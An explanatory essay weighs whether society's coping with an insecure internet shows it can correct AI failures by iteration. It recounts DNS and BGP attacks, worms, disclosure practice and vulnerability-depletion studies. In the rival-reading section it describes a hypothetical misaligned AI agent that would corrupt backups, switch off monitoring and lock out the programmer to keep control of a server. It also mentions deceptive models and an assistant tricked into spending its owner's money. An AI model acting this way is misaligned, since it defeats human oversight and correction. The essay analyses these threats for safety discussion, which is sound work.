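# Internet insecurity as evidence on whether society can cope with AI failures

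## What does the argument from the insecure internet claim?

The argument from the insecure internet draws an analogy between internet security and artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers built the internet, and most of the software on it, with little protection against hostile users. People have been breaking into it for decades, but much of ordinary life still runs on it. Some writers conclude that society can deal with AI failures in the same way, by repairing each one after it appears. Others think society coped with bad security because the attackers were humans with limited skill and aims, and they see no reason to expect such limits in a powerful AI system.

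In *What can we learn from insecure domains?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Logan Zoellner (2024) asks: "If the world is so fragile, why does it keep not ending?" He writes that computer security is terrible, and that anyone who has run a public web server has seen its log fill up with attempted attacks. He also claims that basically every computer on the internet carries malware (hostile software), though a commenter suggested that he probably meant constant attempts at attack. He says that cryptocurrency users can lose all their funds with one wrong click, and that nearly every project is a scam. Yet he observes that people of normal intelligence use both computers and cryptocurrency without losing everything, even though cleverer people could make money by robbing them. He adds the example of nuclear weapons, a badly secured technology that could have ended civilisation but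 so far has not. He calls such cases a standing challenge to the "fragile world hypothesis".

The phrase is also the title of a paper by David Manheim. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* proposed that a certain kind of complexity makes a civilisation fragile, perhaps inevitably, and that this fragility can itself lead to catastrophe. Manheim presented the idea as a special case of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. According to the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom's view is that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly destroys itself unless it takes extraordinary precautions. Neither hypothesis, as stated here, predicts that the world should have ended by 2024, so the world's survival doesn't refute them. Zoellner's question is a stronger objection to the cruder expectation that a system this badly defended ought to have become unusable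 soon after clever people started attacking it.

In the comments, Zoellner was more careful than his slogan. He denied saying that dangerous things are safe. He wanted to know which strategies people use in dangerous places and how far those strategies stretch, including what happens to ordinary users when an AI far smarter than any human writes the malware. He resisted trial and error as the explanation, because money sent to a wrong cryptocurrency address is gone, and people who enter a card number at an online shop they have never used usually get what they ordered the first time. A commenter called tailcalled objected that no general law connects these examples. Nuclear deterrence and Bitcoin work on different principles, tailcalled argued, and we learn more by asking what prevented the expected disaster in each case. That seems right, and it is a good reason to study the internet by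 itself and not as an instance of a rule about dangerous things.

### One flaw and its repair

Suppose an online shop shows each customer an invoice on a page whose URL ends in the order number, such as 1041. The programmer forgot to make the server check who is asking, so a customer who changes 1041 to 1040 sees a stranger's name, address and purchases. This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. A short program that runs through all the numbers and saves every invoice is an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw. A *patch* is a code change that fixes the flaw, in this case a line or two that checks whether the order belongs to the account requesting it and refuses if it does not.

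A software flaw is a *zero-day* while the people who could repair it do not know about it or have no fix yet. In *coordinated disclosure*, a customer who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. A patch protects a shop that runs the software only once somebody installs it there. The shop's *exposure window* is the time between the first available exploit and that installation. *Incident response* means detecting a breach, stopping it, removing the intruder and restoring service.

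None of this gets the copied invoices back. Correction after a failure repairs the system but doesn't undo the victims' losses, so it suits harms that people can bear and carry on after.

### The optimistic argument

Written out, the optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. The internet was insecure from the start.
2. Clever people had reasons to attack it, and they did.
3. It stayed usable because people corrected its faults after each failure.
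4. Failures of AI resemble failures of computer security in the ways that matter.
5. So society can cope with failures of AI by correcting them as they come.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) comes close to this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argues there that protecting the internet took a whole field, with encryption, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams, rather than any single policy or company. The field never removed the risk but "reduced it to a level society could live with", and OpenAI says AI will need "something analogous". OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, because it sells AI and asks in the same document for minimal extra regulation of almost all present uses. It does not go as far as step 5, however. OpenAI treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic, and holds that nobody should deploy such a system without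 being able to control it.

Wojciech Zaremba (2026), in *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, extends the comparison to fire and electricity. Fires burned down cities and early wiring killed people, but societies eventually developed hydrants, building codes, circuit breakers and testing laboratories. Zaremba sees one critical difference with AI: societies had millennia to learn to live with fire and decades to learn to live with electricity, but they will have years for AI. This concession is significant because correction takes time. If a technology changes faster than people can repair it, the analogy would fail at step 4 even if the other steps held.

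The general position is the *iterative view*, which holds that developers can make AI safe enough by deploying it, observing its failures and correcting them. The view does not depend on evidence from the internet, but the internet is a convenient example because many people have watched the process more or less work there.

### Muddling through and resilience

Charles Lindblom defended this way of proceeding long before the debate about AI. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he compared two ways an official could make policy on inflation. The official could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, set out every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices, and choose the policy that attains the most of these values. Or the official could take a simple aim, such as keeping prices level, and disregard most of the rest. Lindblom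 defended the second method, taken in small steps, because he thought nobody knows enough about society to avoid repeated error. *Muddling through* has since come to mean coping by small corrections after failures, without a redesign that prevents them.

Lindblom argued that a policy-maker who proceeds in small steps avoids "serious lasting mistakes", for four reasons. The policy-maker knows from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. Big jumps, which would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, are unnecessary. Each new step tests the predictions behind the last one. The policy-maker can often correct a past error fairly quickly.

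Lindblom expects mistakes, and promises only that people can undo them before they become "lasting". A software patch usually meets his conditions well: it resembles thousands of earlier patches, it changes little, its effects show up soon, and another patch can reverse it. Releasing a much more capable AI system less clearly counts as a small step, and his last reason fails if the mistake removes the people who would have corrected it. Jonathan Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning from his argument for small steps, and judges that the critique has held up well. One can accept that critique and still doubt that small steps are safe everywhere.

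Aaron Wildavsky developed a similar idea into a theory of risk in *Searching for Safety* (1988). *Anticipation*, which he calls "a mode of control by a central mind", means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. *Resilience* is the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they arrive, "learning to bounce back". A shop practises anticipation when it hires someone to search its code for flaws before it opens, and builds resilience when it keeps backups, watches its logs and employs people who can write a patch overnight.

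To anticipate well, people must know what harm to expect, how probable it is and what would prevent it, and often they cannot know all this, as Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety*. Resilience requires less foresight but a large stock of general resources, such as knowledge, wealth, communications and working organisations. Wildavsky therefore preferred resilience except where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it, according to James Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). He added a "rule of sacrifice", by which the whole stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. The internet fits this fairly well, since other companies can learn what to repair when one is broken into.

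But backups protect the whole only while its parts fail independently. Short thought this condition critical, because the parts of large and closely coupled systems can fail together. He also pointed to thresholds beyond which recovery may be impossible, with the biosphere as his example. Wildavsky had seen the difficulty ten years before his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that reacting is enough for evils that people can overcome, but that a society in a precarious position would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". They also recognized that there is no limit to the disasters that might happen, and that a society could use up its resources forestalling ones that never would.

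A leading theorist of resilience allowed an exception for *irrecoverable loss*, meaning harm that leaves no means of correction. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether AI falls under that exception.

### The rival reading

Critics of the optimistic argument accept most of its history and explain it differently.

1. Attackers have broken into computers throughout the life of the internet, and correction never stopped them.
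2. Society survived because the attackers were human. They were limited in number, speed and skill, and most of them wanted things, such as money, that are worth having only while society goes on working.
3. A capable misaligned agent need not share those limits or those wants.
4. So the record gives little reason to expect that society would survive a failure involving such an agent.

A *misaligned agent* is an AI system that acts on its own towards ends its developers or users did not intend. Zaremba also describes the possibility of models that deceive people or end up "pursuing goals beyond their design". Such an agent differs from a criminal who uses AI as a tool, because there is no person behind it whom the police could arrest or a ransom might satisfy. In the example of the shop, a thief copies the invoices and leaves, whereas an agent trying to keep control of the server would have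 reason to corrupt the backups, switch off the monitoring and lock out the programmer who could write the patch.

A milder form of the worry does not depend on a misaligned agent. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argued that improvised protections had been adequate and would probably remain so. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Bruce Schneier (2019) agreed that they had been adequate but doubted that this would continue. He wrote that "automation, autonomy, and physical agency" will turn computer security from a matter of data into a matter of life and death.

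Step 3 relies on the idea of a *first critical try*, the first time an AI system could cause a disaster that leaves no one able to correct the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses the phrase prominently and lists reasons to expect such a try to end in human extinction. Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from the fatal error itself. He also warns that problems that a first patch suppressed in a weaker system may recur in a stronger one.

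A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) sharpens the definition by describing a critical try as one "where the act of trying is likely to prevent further ...". Suppose an asteroid is approaching. If engineers can send a second spacecraft to deflect it after the first one misses, they face a deadline but have more than one try. If they build a shield close to the Earth, they find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives. The asteroid is equally deadly in both cases, but if the shield fails, there is no time to try anything else.

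The forum post *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* argues that the record of software counts against the optimist, since programs so rarely work the first time. The objection is good but limited. Decades of patching are evidence that people do well on second and third attempts, but also that the earlier attempts went wrong.

Defenders of the iterative view can accept that critical tries exist. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" before any such moment. Readers quote that line in the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2026 post, where everybody accepts that weak systems teach something but people disagree about whether they teach enough. One commenter compares the optimists to someone who is asked whether this month's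 sales of paintings will cover the rent and answers that sales bring in money. The comparison is fair against anyone who argues only that weak systems teach something, but it doesn't settle how much they teach, which the pessimists' case also depends on. Another commenter, borrowing from control engineering, describes failure as a system going off course faster than its controller can correct it. By that description, correction has roughly kept pace on the internet, and the argument is about whether it would keep pace with AI.

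Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, thinks people could plausibly avoid some critical tries altogether, and wants them to ensure that no single AI system is ever in a position to kill everyone and take over. He expects other kinds of critical try to be harder to avoid once superhuman AI agents work throughout the economy.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Both readings become easier to judge once one takes apart what "the internet turned out fine" might mean:

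- The internet survived, in the sense that it stayed usable and society could bear the losses.
- Patching, together with disclosure and incident response, is why it survived.
- The same cause would also keep failures of AI within bounds.

Optimists and pessimists mostly agree that society has survived an insecure internet, though they would disagree about whether "fine" is the right word for how it has done. The implications for AI depend on why society survived and whether the same cause would apply to AI failures.

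Patching may deserve less credit than the argument gives it. In a comment on Zoellner's post, tailcalled attributed the safety of card payments to extra identity checks and to banks that detect, block and reverse fraudulent transactions, none of which repairs software flaws. If measures like these were the main protection, or if attackers had too little motive, then patching did not produce the outcome credited to it. Short criticized a similar inference by Wildavsky, who had reasoned that because society grows safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short answered that some of the improvement came from public health monitoring, in which governments had played a more active and anticipatory part than Wildavsky's preferences would seem to allow.

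To carry over to AI failures, the argument has to cover two quite different situations. In one, the AI system is the flawed product. For example, a stranger tricks a shopping assistant into spending its owner's money, and the developer has to find a fix that works on an AI model the way patches work on ordinary programs. In the other, the AI system is the intruder, and the internet's existing defences have to hold against it. A remedy that works well in one situation could be useless in the other.

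## How was the internet built without security, and how is it repaired?

The engineers who designed the internet ranked their goals, and protection against hostile users was not among them. David Clark, who had helped to lead the work, gives the ranking in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988). The main goal was to connect existing networks. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted the users of a packet radio network to reach the large computers on its older network, the ARPANET. Seven further goals followed in order of importance. The first was to keep communication going when networks or gateways (the machines that pass traffic between networks) failed. Next came support for different services, support for different kinds of network, distributed management, low cost, and ease of attaching new computers. Tracking who used what came last.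 Clark thought a different order would have produced an entirely different network.

When Clark reread the paper in 2013, he noticed that the list does not contain the word "security", which he found "somewhat odd". He could no longer work out what he and his colleagues had been thinking. The closest item on the list is survival under failure. The designers had a military setting in mind, but Clark points out that the 1988 text contains no hint that anyone might cause failures on purpose. When he wrote requirements for a future internet around 2008, he put security first.

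The designers' original priorities shaped how the internet works. Each conversation between two computers needs a running record of which packets have arrived. If gateways kept that record, losing a gateway would end the conversation, so the designers kept it in the two computers at the ends. This made the network robust but required more trust in whatever computers people attached to it. Because the internet had to accept almost any existing network, it required very little of them beyond carrying a packet of reasonable size with reasonable reliability, and none of its requirements concerned the sender's honesty.

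The early internet's trust in its users was more reasonable than it looks now. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, a network database listed about 200 host computers in 1982 and more than 60,000 by early 1989. The users were mostly researchers, and the government kept its classified systems physically separate. DARPA left the security of each computer to the university or agency that owned it, reasoning that the owner knew best how much protection it needed. Security therefore depended on many separate administrators, some of whom did the job badly.

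### Names and routes

The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory. When a customer types the name of an online shop, the customer's computer queries a nearby server, called a resolver, for the shop's numerical address. The resolver sends a query to the server responsible for the shop's name and stores the answer for a while to reuse for later customers. To match replies to queries, it labels each query with a number from 0 to 65,535 and accepts the first reply with the same number.

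Anyone who gets a forged reply with the right number to the resolver before the genuine one can therefore send the shop's customers to a copy of the shop, an attack called *cache poisoning*. If the numbers are properly random, an attacker needs 32,768 guesses on average, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). Engineers had long known about the weakness. Bellovin (2008) reminded network operators, in a message also titled *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, that the DNS specialist Paul Vixie had described the basic attack in 1995, in a section headed "What We Cannot Fix".

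Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. Boston University's *Border Gateway Protocol and insecurity* recounts that Yakov Rekhter and Kirk Lougheed sketched it on three napkins in January 1989 as a quick fix. It still directs long-distance traffic. APNIC Labs' *A Survey on Securing Inter-Domain Routing Part 1* compares it to a rumour. Each network hears of a route from a neighbour, adds its own number to the path and passes the route on. Routers generally pick the shortest path unless an administrator has set other preferences. But an announcement for a small block of addresses takes priority over one for a larger block that contains it.

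Suppose the shop's address lies in a large block that its internet provider announces. If a stranger's network announces only a smaller block containing that address, routers elsewhere tend to send the shop's traffic to the stranger, because BGP cannot itself check who is entitled to announce which addresses. *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* (2006), published by the internet standards body IETF, describes a protocol designed "with little consideration for protection of the information it carries".

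### The first worm and the first emergency team

Intruders were common well before the public heard of them. Bellovin's *35 Years of Defending the Internet* retells the case of Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, who found a hacker in 1986 while investigating a 75-cent accounting discrepancy. The hacker got in with default and guessed passwords, and Stoll needed almost a year to trace him. The FBI was not interested in a 75-cent loss. Most of the administrators Stoll contacted had hackers in their systems too.

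On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It spread through two software flaws and weak passwords, and it multiplied so fast that it clogged the machines it reached. GAO estimated that it affected up to 6,000 computers. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, apparently without permanent damage. GAO added that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage or exposed private information, so the mild outcome was partly due to how Morris wrote the program, as well as to the response.

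The responders had no central organisation to call, and administrators struggled to pass on warnings, coordinate their work and distribute fixes. Castro's *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation* records that the participants agreed on a central coordination centre where site managers could report problems and get solutions. DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University before the end of the year. It is now the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, and many countries later founded similar teams.

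An emergency team could not make anyone install a patch. GAO described later break-ins through a known flaw. In one case the maker had not supplied the fix, and in another the site had not installed the fix it was given. The worm did not immediately change how engineers designed protocols either, as Rekhter and Lougheed sketched BGP on napkins two months later without building in security.

### Who should hear about a flaw, and when

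In its early years CERT/CC passed reports of flaws to the software makers and kept the details secret until a fix was ready. Many researchers came to think that this secrecy let the makers leave flaws unfixed. From 1993 they could use a mailing list, Bugtraq, for *full disclosure*, which meant publishing all the details of a flaw immediately so that users could protect themselves and the maker had to act. Opponents said that this also showed any attacker how to exploit the flaw.

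Both complaints had some merit. Companies often repaired flaws only after hackers or academics had made them public, the Daily Herald reported, and few would pay for the overhauls that would have prevented more, because customers were buying features. Critics called the practice "patch and pray". Secure designs did exist, but Schneier's *What Will It Take?* mentions that older operating systems such as MULTICS lost out in a market that did not reward security. But attackers did use what they read on mailing lists. Bellovin notes that they also take patches apart to find the underlying flaw, so even an unannounced repair reveals something about it.

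Coordinated disclosure grew out of this quarrel as a compromise, and its important part is the deadline. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, later set its deadline at 90 days.

A shared list of flaws and payments for reporting them made the system easier to run. Different companies used to give the same flaw different names, which made it hard to know whether a product had been repaired. To fix this, in 1999 the non-profit MITRE Corporation began the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which gives each publicly known flaw one number. The payments began in 1995, when Netscape started rewarding people who reported flaws in its browser. Such *bug bounties* spread slowly, and Google began a large programme only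 in 2010, followed by Microsoft in 2013. They gave people who found flaws a legal buyer for what they might otherwise have sold to criminals.

### The worm years

Organisations that could not harden every computer linked their network to the internet through a *firewall*, a single guarded connection where a few professionals could inspect the traffic. This worked fairly well in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade, as Bellovin describes, too much was going around the firewall or through it. The ILOVEYOU worm arrived as ordinary email. Employees' laptops picked up Code Red outside the office and carried it in. Meanwhile, software companies were adding code much faster than they could check it.

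From 1999 to 2004 a new worm disrupted large parts of the internet every few months, and one estimate puts the total cost above $250 billion. The fastest was Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its course from networks that happened to record its traffic. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for each target to answer before it could send itself, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply.

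The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Slammer's own traffic congested the networks and slowed its spread, but it still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed.

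Microsoft had released the patch six months before Slammer spread, and computers that had it installed were safe. Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came too late to save more than a few of the unpatched computers. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not react fast enough and that defences against worms would have to be automatic. They also thought that luck had limited the damage, because Slammer carried no destructive instructions and used a channel that administrators could block without stopping much critical traffic. If it had spread through DNS or the web, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself.

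Slammer is an awkward case for the optimistic argument. People cleaned up afterwards and the internet kept working, but the cleanup came too late to limit the initial damage. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that the investment bank where he worked on security disconnected from the internet for a week to install a patch that had been available since the previous July.

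Customers eventually lost patience with Microsoft. After Code Red, the consultancy Gartner advised companies to drop Microsoft's web server, and in early 2002 Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features. According to an account that Healey quotes, security engineers spent two months retraining 8,500 employees to design secure software. Almost a year later, the Slammer worm spread through code that Microsoft had sold before the retraining. As Bellovin says, nobody had the time or money to rewrite all the old programs. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on the second Tuesday of each month so that administrators could plan for them, with exceptions for flaws that attackers were already using. Later versions of Windows install patches without waiting for the owner to decide.

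The great worms stopped soon afterwards, and the reform may have helped. Bellovin also credits a change in attackers' motives. They had discovered that they could make money from hacked computers, and a worm that shut down the internet would have hurt their income.

### One flaw from report to repair

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to make the old attack on DNS far more effective. He told reporters that he had found it by accident, according to ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008). Until then, the wait between attempts had been the main protection for resolvers. If the genuine reply arrived before a forged one was accepted, the resolver stored the genuine address and did not ask again until it expired, perhaps a day later.

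Kaminsky's method removed the wait by asking the resolver for made-up names under the shop's domain. Each request uses a new name, which gives the attacker another chance to beat the real reply with a forged one. The forged reply can carry an additional record with a false address, which the resolver also stores. The attacker can keep guessing until a forged reply is accepted, and then controls where the shop's customers go.

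A few people, including CERT/CC, heard about the flaw privately on 19 March. On 31 March, 16 researchers met at Microsoft's headquarters. Some had boarded planes without knowing what the flaw was, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. Because the flaw was in the protocol, it affected many companies' products, and a patch from any one company would have shown attackers where to look in the others' products. The group decided that all the companies would release their patches on the same day.

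They also settled on a stopgap. A resolver sends its questions from a numbered port, and most resolvers picked one port at startup and kept it. The patch made them choose a random port for every question, so that a forged reply had to match the port as well as the question's ID number. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber 2008), a CERT case study, counts about 2<sup>14</sup> usable ports. The patch therefore raised the number of possibilities an attacker faced from 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, to 2<sup>16</sup> × 2<sup>14</sup> = 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion. It also had the advantage of not revealing exactly what Kaminsky had found. The patch made the attack impractical, but the CERT Coordination Center stated that only a change to the protocol could rule it out.

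**Embargo.** CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 vendors. It sent a first message without details, to find out who had written their own DNS software, and a second with the full technical description and the timetable. Hewlett-Packard heard on 21 April, Cisco on 1 May, Apple on 5 May and the Linux distributor Gentoo on 6 June. Some large internet providers, such as Comcast, received patches early. Despite the number of people involved, the flaw stayed secret for the fourteen weeks between the meeting and the release. Faber judges that the long delay added minimal risk. That looks right in hindsight, although a careful attacker who had found the flaw independently might have gone unnoticed.

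The vendors released their patches on Tuesday 8 July, Microsoft's regular patch day, and CERT/CC announced that the flaw existed. It was listed as CVE-2008-1447. Some vendors were not ready, and Force10 Networks first declared its products unaffected, then had to correct itself.

Kaminsky planned to give the details at the Black Hat security conference on 7 August, so that server owners would have a month to install the patch. According to a timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, someone speculating on a blog got the flaw more or less right on 21 July, thirteen days after the patch was released. The security firm Matasano confirmed it by publishing a post it had prepared in advance, which it then withdrew. Working exploit code appeared on 23 July. News broke on 30 July that attackers had poisoned a server at AT&T, affecting the author of the first published exploit, among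 others.

**Installation.** Faber measured how fast the patch spread. Home users' computers also needed it, because they send DNS queries too. Of these computers, 70 per cent were vulnerable at the start and 47 per cent after the first weekend. Larger organisations patched their servers more slowly. The vulnerable share of those servers started at 62 per cent, fell by about 10 points in the first week and 8 points in each week after that, and levelled off after a month with a quarter still vulnerable. These figures imply that more than two-fifths of the servers were unprotected when the exploit appeared. Administrators who had installed the patch by then were never exposed to the exploit, while those who waited for Kaminsky's talk were exposed for fifteen days.

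**Monitoring.** Within days of the release, DNS-OARC and others offered tests that let people check whether their resolver chose its ports at random. These helped even those who had patched, because some routers and firewalls rewrite port numbers in outgoing queries, which can undo the patch. Faber estimates this affected 5 to 10 per cent. Other tools looked for the floods of unexpected replies that an attack produces.

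Faber concludes that responsible disclosure worked. This is a participant's verdict, since CERT/CC ran the process, but the measurements mostly support it because most servers were safe within a month and there were few known attacks. The case also supports the other side. Clegg (2008), in *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, lists three DNS programs that were not vulnerable. One was djbdns, whose author, Daniel J. Bernstein, had built in random ports years earlier because it was sensible design. The emergency work by 150 vendors consisted largely of adding the same protection.

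### Devices that nobody updates

Bernstein and Microsoft exemplify two approaches to safety that Bruce Schneier contrasts in his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018). The makers of aircraft, medicines and bridges try to get safety right the first time, with years of testing and certification, because mistakes kill people. Software companies release early and rely on fixing mistakes quickly. This is close to Wildavsky's contrast between anticipation and resilience. Schneier thinks quick fixes suit complicated programs that change constantly and whose failures used to lose only data, so he does not attribute the software companies' approach to carelessness alone.

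Fixing a flaw quickly requires someone to write the patch, a way to deliver it, and an owner who installs it or lets it install automatically. Phones and laptops have all three. Their makers keep large security teams, and people replace the devices every few years. An internet-connected camera or a cheap home router often has none of the three. The manufacturer earns little on each one, and either moves its engineers to the next model or never employed any. Some devices can't receive patches at all, so the only way to fix them is to replace them. People also keep a refrigerator or a thermostat for far longer than anyone supports its software. Bellovin reaches the same conclusion from the engineering side: "We can do patching, but not for IoT" (the Internet of Things, meaning such devices).

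In the Mirai attack of 2016, attackers took over huge numbers of connected devices whose owners had never changed the factory password, and used them to flood major internet services in North America and Europe until the services stopped responding. Most owners had little reason to care, because their devices kept working and the damage fell on strangers. Schneier expects no improvement until the economic incentives change, and he thinks those depend on political incentives. He also concedes that most people hardly notice even spectacular failures, and that such outages are temporary. So Mirai is good evidence that these devices don't get patched, but weaker evidence that society can't live with insecure devices. Schneier worries more about the same neglect in cars and medical equipment, where failures can kill. Some governments have begun to push manufacturers to make products secure before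 selling them. British law, for instance, has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since 2024.

### What people redesigned

Engineers have kept the internet going by patching it and by replacing some of its unsafe parts. The biggest change for ordinary users was encrypted web traffic. On the early web, anyone on the path between a customer and a shop could read or alter the pages. Netscape introduced encryption in the mid-1990s, but for years websites used it mainly for passwords and payments. Encryption became normal for nearly the whole web after 2015, when the non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving away the necessary certificates and browsers started to warn about unencrypted pages.

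Encryption also makes attacks on DNS and BGP less effective. A forged address may still take the customer to the wrong server, but that server cannot prove that it is the shop, so the browser warns the customer. Bellovin observes that certificates did little against fake banking sites in the 2000s because people did not notice when one was missing. The protection became effective once browsers detected missing certificates for them.

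The Morris worm and Slammer both used a *buffer overflow*, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved room for, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory with the attacker's instructions. Bellovin estimated that such flaws once accounted for about half of all attacks. New protections in processors, compilers and operating systems now stop most buffer overflows, including those that exploit flaws nobody has found yet, whereas a patch fixes only a single known flaw. Attackers have adapted by combining several flaws, and a break-in that once required one programming mistake may now require three or four.

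DNS and BGP themselves are only partly rebuilt. DNSSEC, the protocol change CERT/CC had in mind in 2008, adds digital signatures so that a resolver can recognise a forged answer. Engineers signed the top level of the directory in 2010, but many domain owners still have not signed their own names. For BGP, the holder of a block of addresses can now publish a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the statement. This checks only the stated end of a route, so a dishonest network can still invent a short path to the shop that ends at the rightful network.

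## Does finding and fixing flaws get ahead of attackers?

The iterative view depends on fixes accumulating. If a program contains a hundred flaws and its makers fix twenty without adding new ones, attackers have eighty left to look for. If it contains a hundred thousand, fixing twenty changes almost nothing. Patches may even do harm, because attackers can learn from each one about a flaw that still exists on every machine whose owner hasn't installed it. So decades of patching could have made software steadily safer, or could have had little effect. Researchers have tried several times to measure which happened.

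### When it pays to report a flaw

Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), asked whether researchers who find flaws might do better to keep quiet. If a researcher reports a flaw, the maker publishes it together with a patch, and attackers use it against machines that don't yet have the patch. Call the cost of those attacks *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher says nothing and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it costs nothing. But a criminal may find it too, with probability *p*. The criminal then exploits it privately for a while, at a cost of *C*<sub>priv</sub>, until somebody notices and the maker publishes it after all, so that *C*<sub>pub</sub> follows as well. Reporting reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

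*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

Suppose 1,000 online shops run the same software. If a researcher reports a flaw in it, attackers break into 40 shops that are slow to install the patch. If a criminal finds the flaw first, the criminal robs 10 shops before anyone notices, and the other 40 break-ins follow, making 50. If *p* is the chance that a criminal would find the flaw, not reporting it leads to an average of 50*p* break-ins, so reporting is better only if *p* is above 80 per cent. Now suppose the software updates itself, and publication leads to only 2 break-ins. A criminal finding the flaw first then leads to 12, so reporting is better if *p* is above about 17 per cent. Quick installation therefore protects the shops that install quickly and also makes it worthwhile to look for flaws.

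To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that somebody rediscovers a given flaw is then at most the share of the program's flaws that people will ever find. If a program has 100 flaws and people find 20 of them during its lifetime, *p* is at most 20 per cent. If it has 10,000 and people find 20, *p* is at most 0.2 per cent, and reporting a flaw is almost never worthwhile. The value of reporting therefore depends on whether programs have few enough flaws for people to find a large share of them.

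Rescorla thought that delay had some value even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, since most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. He discounted future losses at between 3 and 12 per cent a year. Reporting a flaw now is worthwhile at the 3 per cent rate only if the private phase would add at least 12 per cent to the losses from attacks, and at the 12 per cent rate only if it would add at least 52 per cent. In the example of the shops it adds 25 per cent (10 break-ins on top of 40), so reporting now is worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

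Rescorla left out one possible benefit, that embarrassment pushes makers to write better software, because he knew of no good data for it. He also exempted research into new kinds of flaw from his criticism. Some of his other assumptions deliberately favoured disclosure, such as the assumption that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is a criminal.

### Do programs run out of flaws?

Rescorla then looked for signs of depletion in ICAT, a US government index of published flaws, using the 1,391 flaws he could date after cleaning the data. He found no convincing fall in the number of flaws discovered each quarter in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 became clearly rarer with age. He also found a slow decline when he fitted one curve to all the data, ignoring its known biases. He gives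 the half-life of a flaw as about two and a half years in one passage and three and a half in another, and his fitted curve implies about 2.8 years.

Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The four systems had only 39 to 111 flaws each, so a real decline could easily go unnoticed. He accepted that the evidence was too poor to settle the matter, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks and to automatic patching.

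Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data. For many flaws, ICAT listed only the recent versions of a program that were affected, which made old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter instead studied OpenBSD, a free operating system with a public record of every change to its code, which let them trace each flaw to the version that introduced it. They chose OpenBSD partly because its developers cared unusually about security, so if it showed no improvement, other systems presumably wouldn't either.

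The study found 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 had been in the code since the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. In a model fitted to the dates, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The same model estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by then, which would leave roughly 40 hidden.

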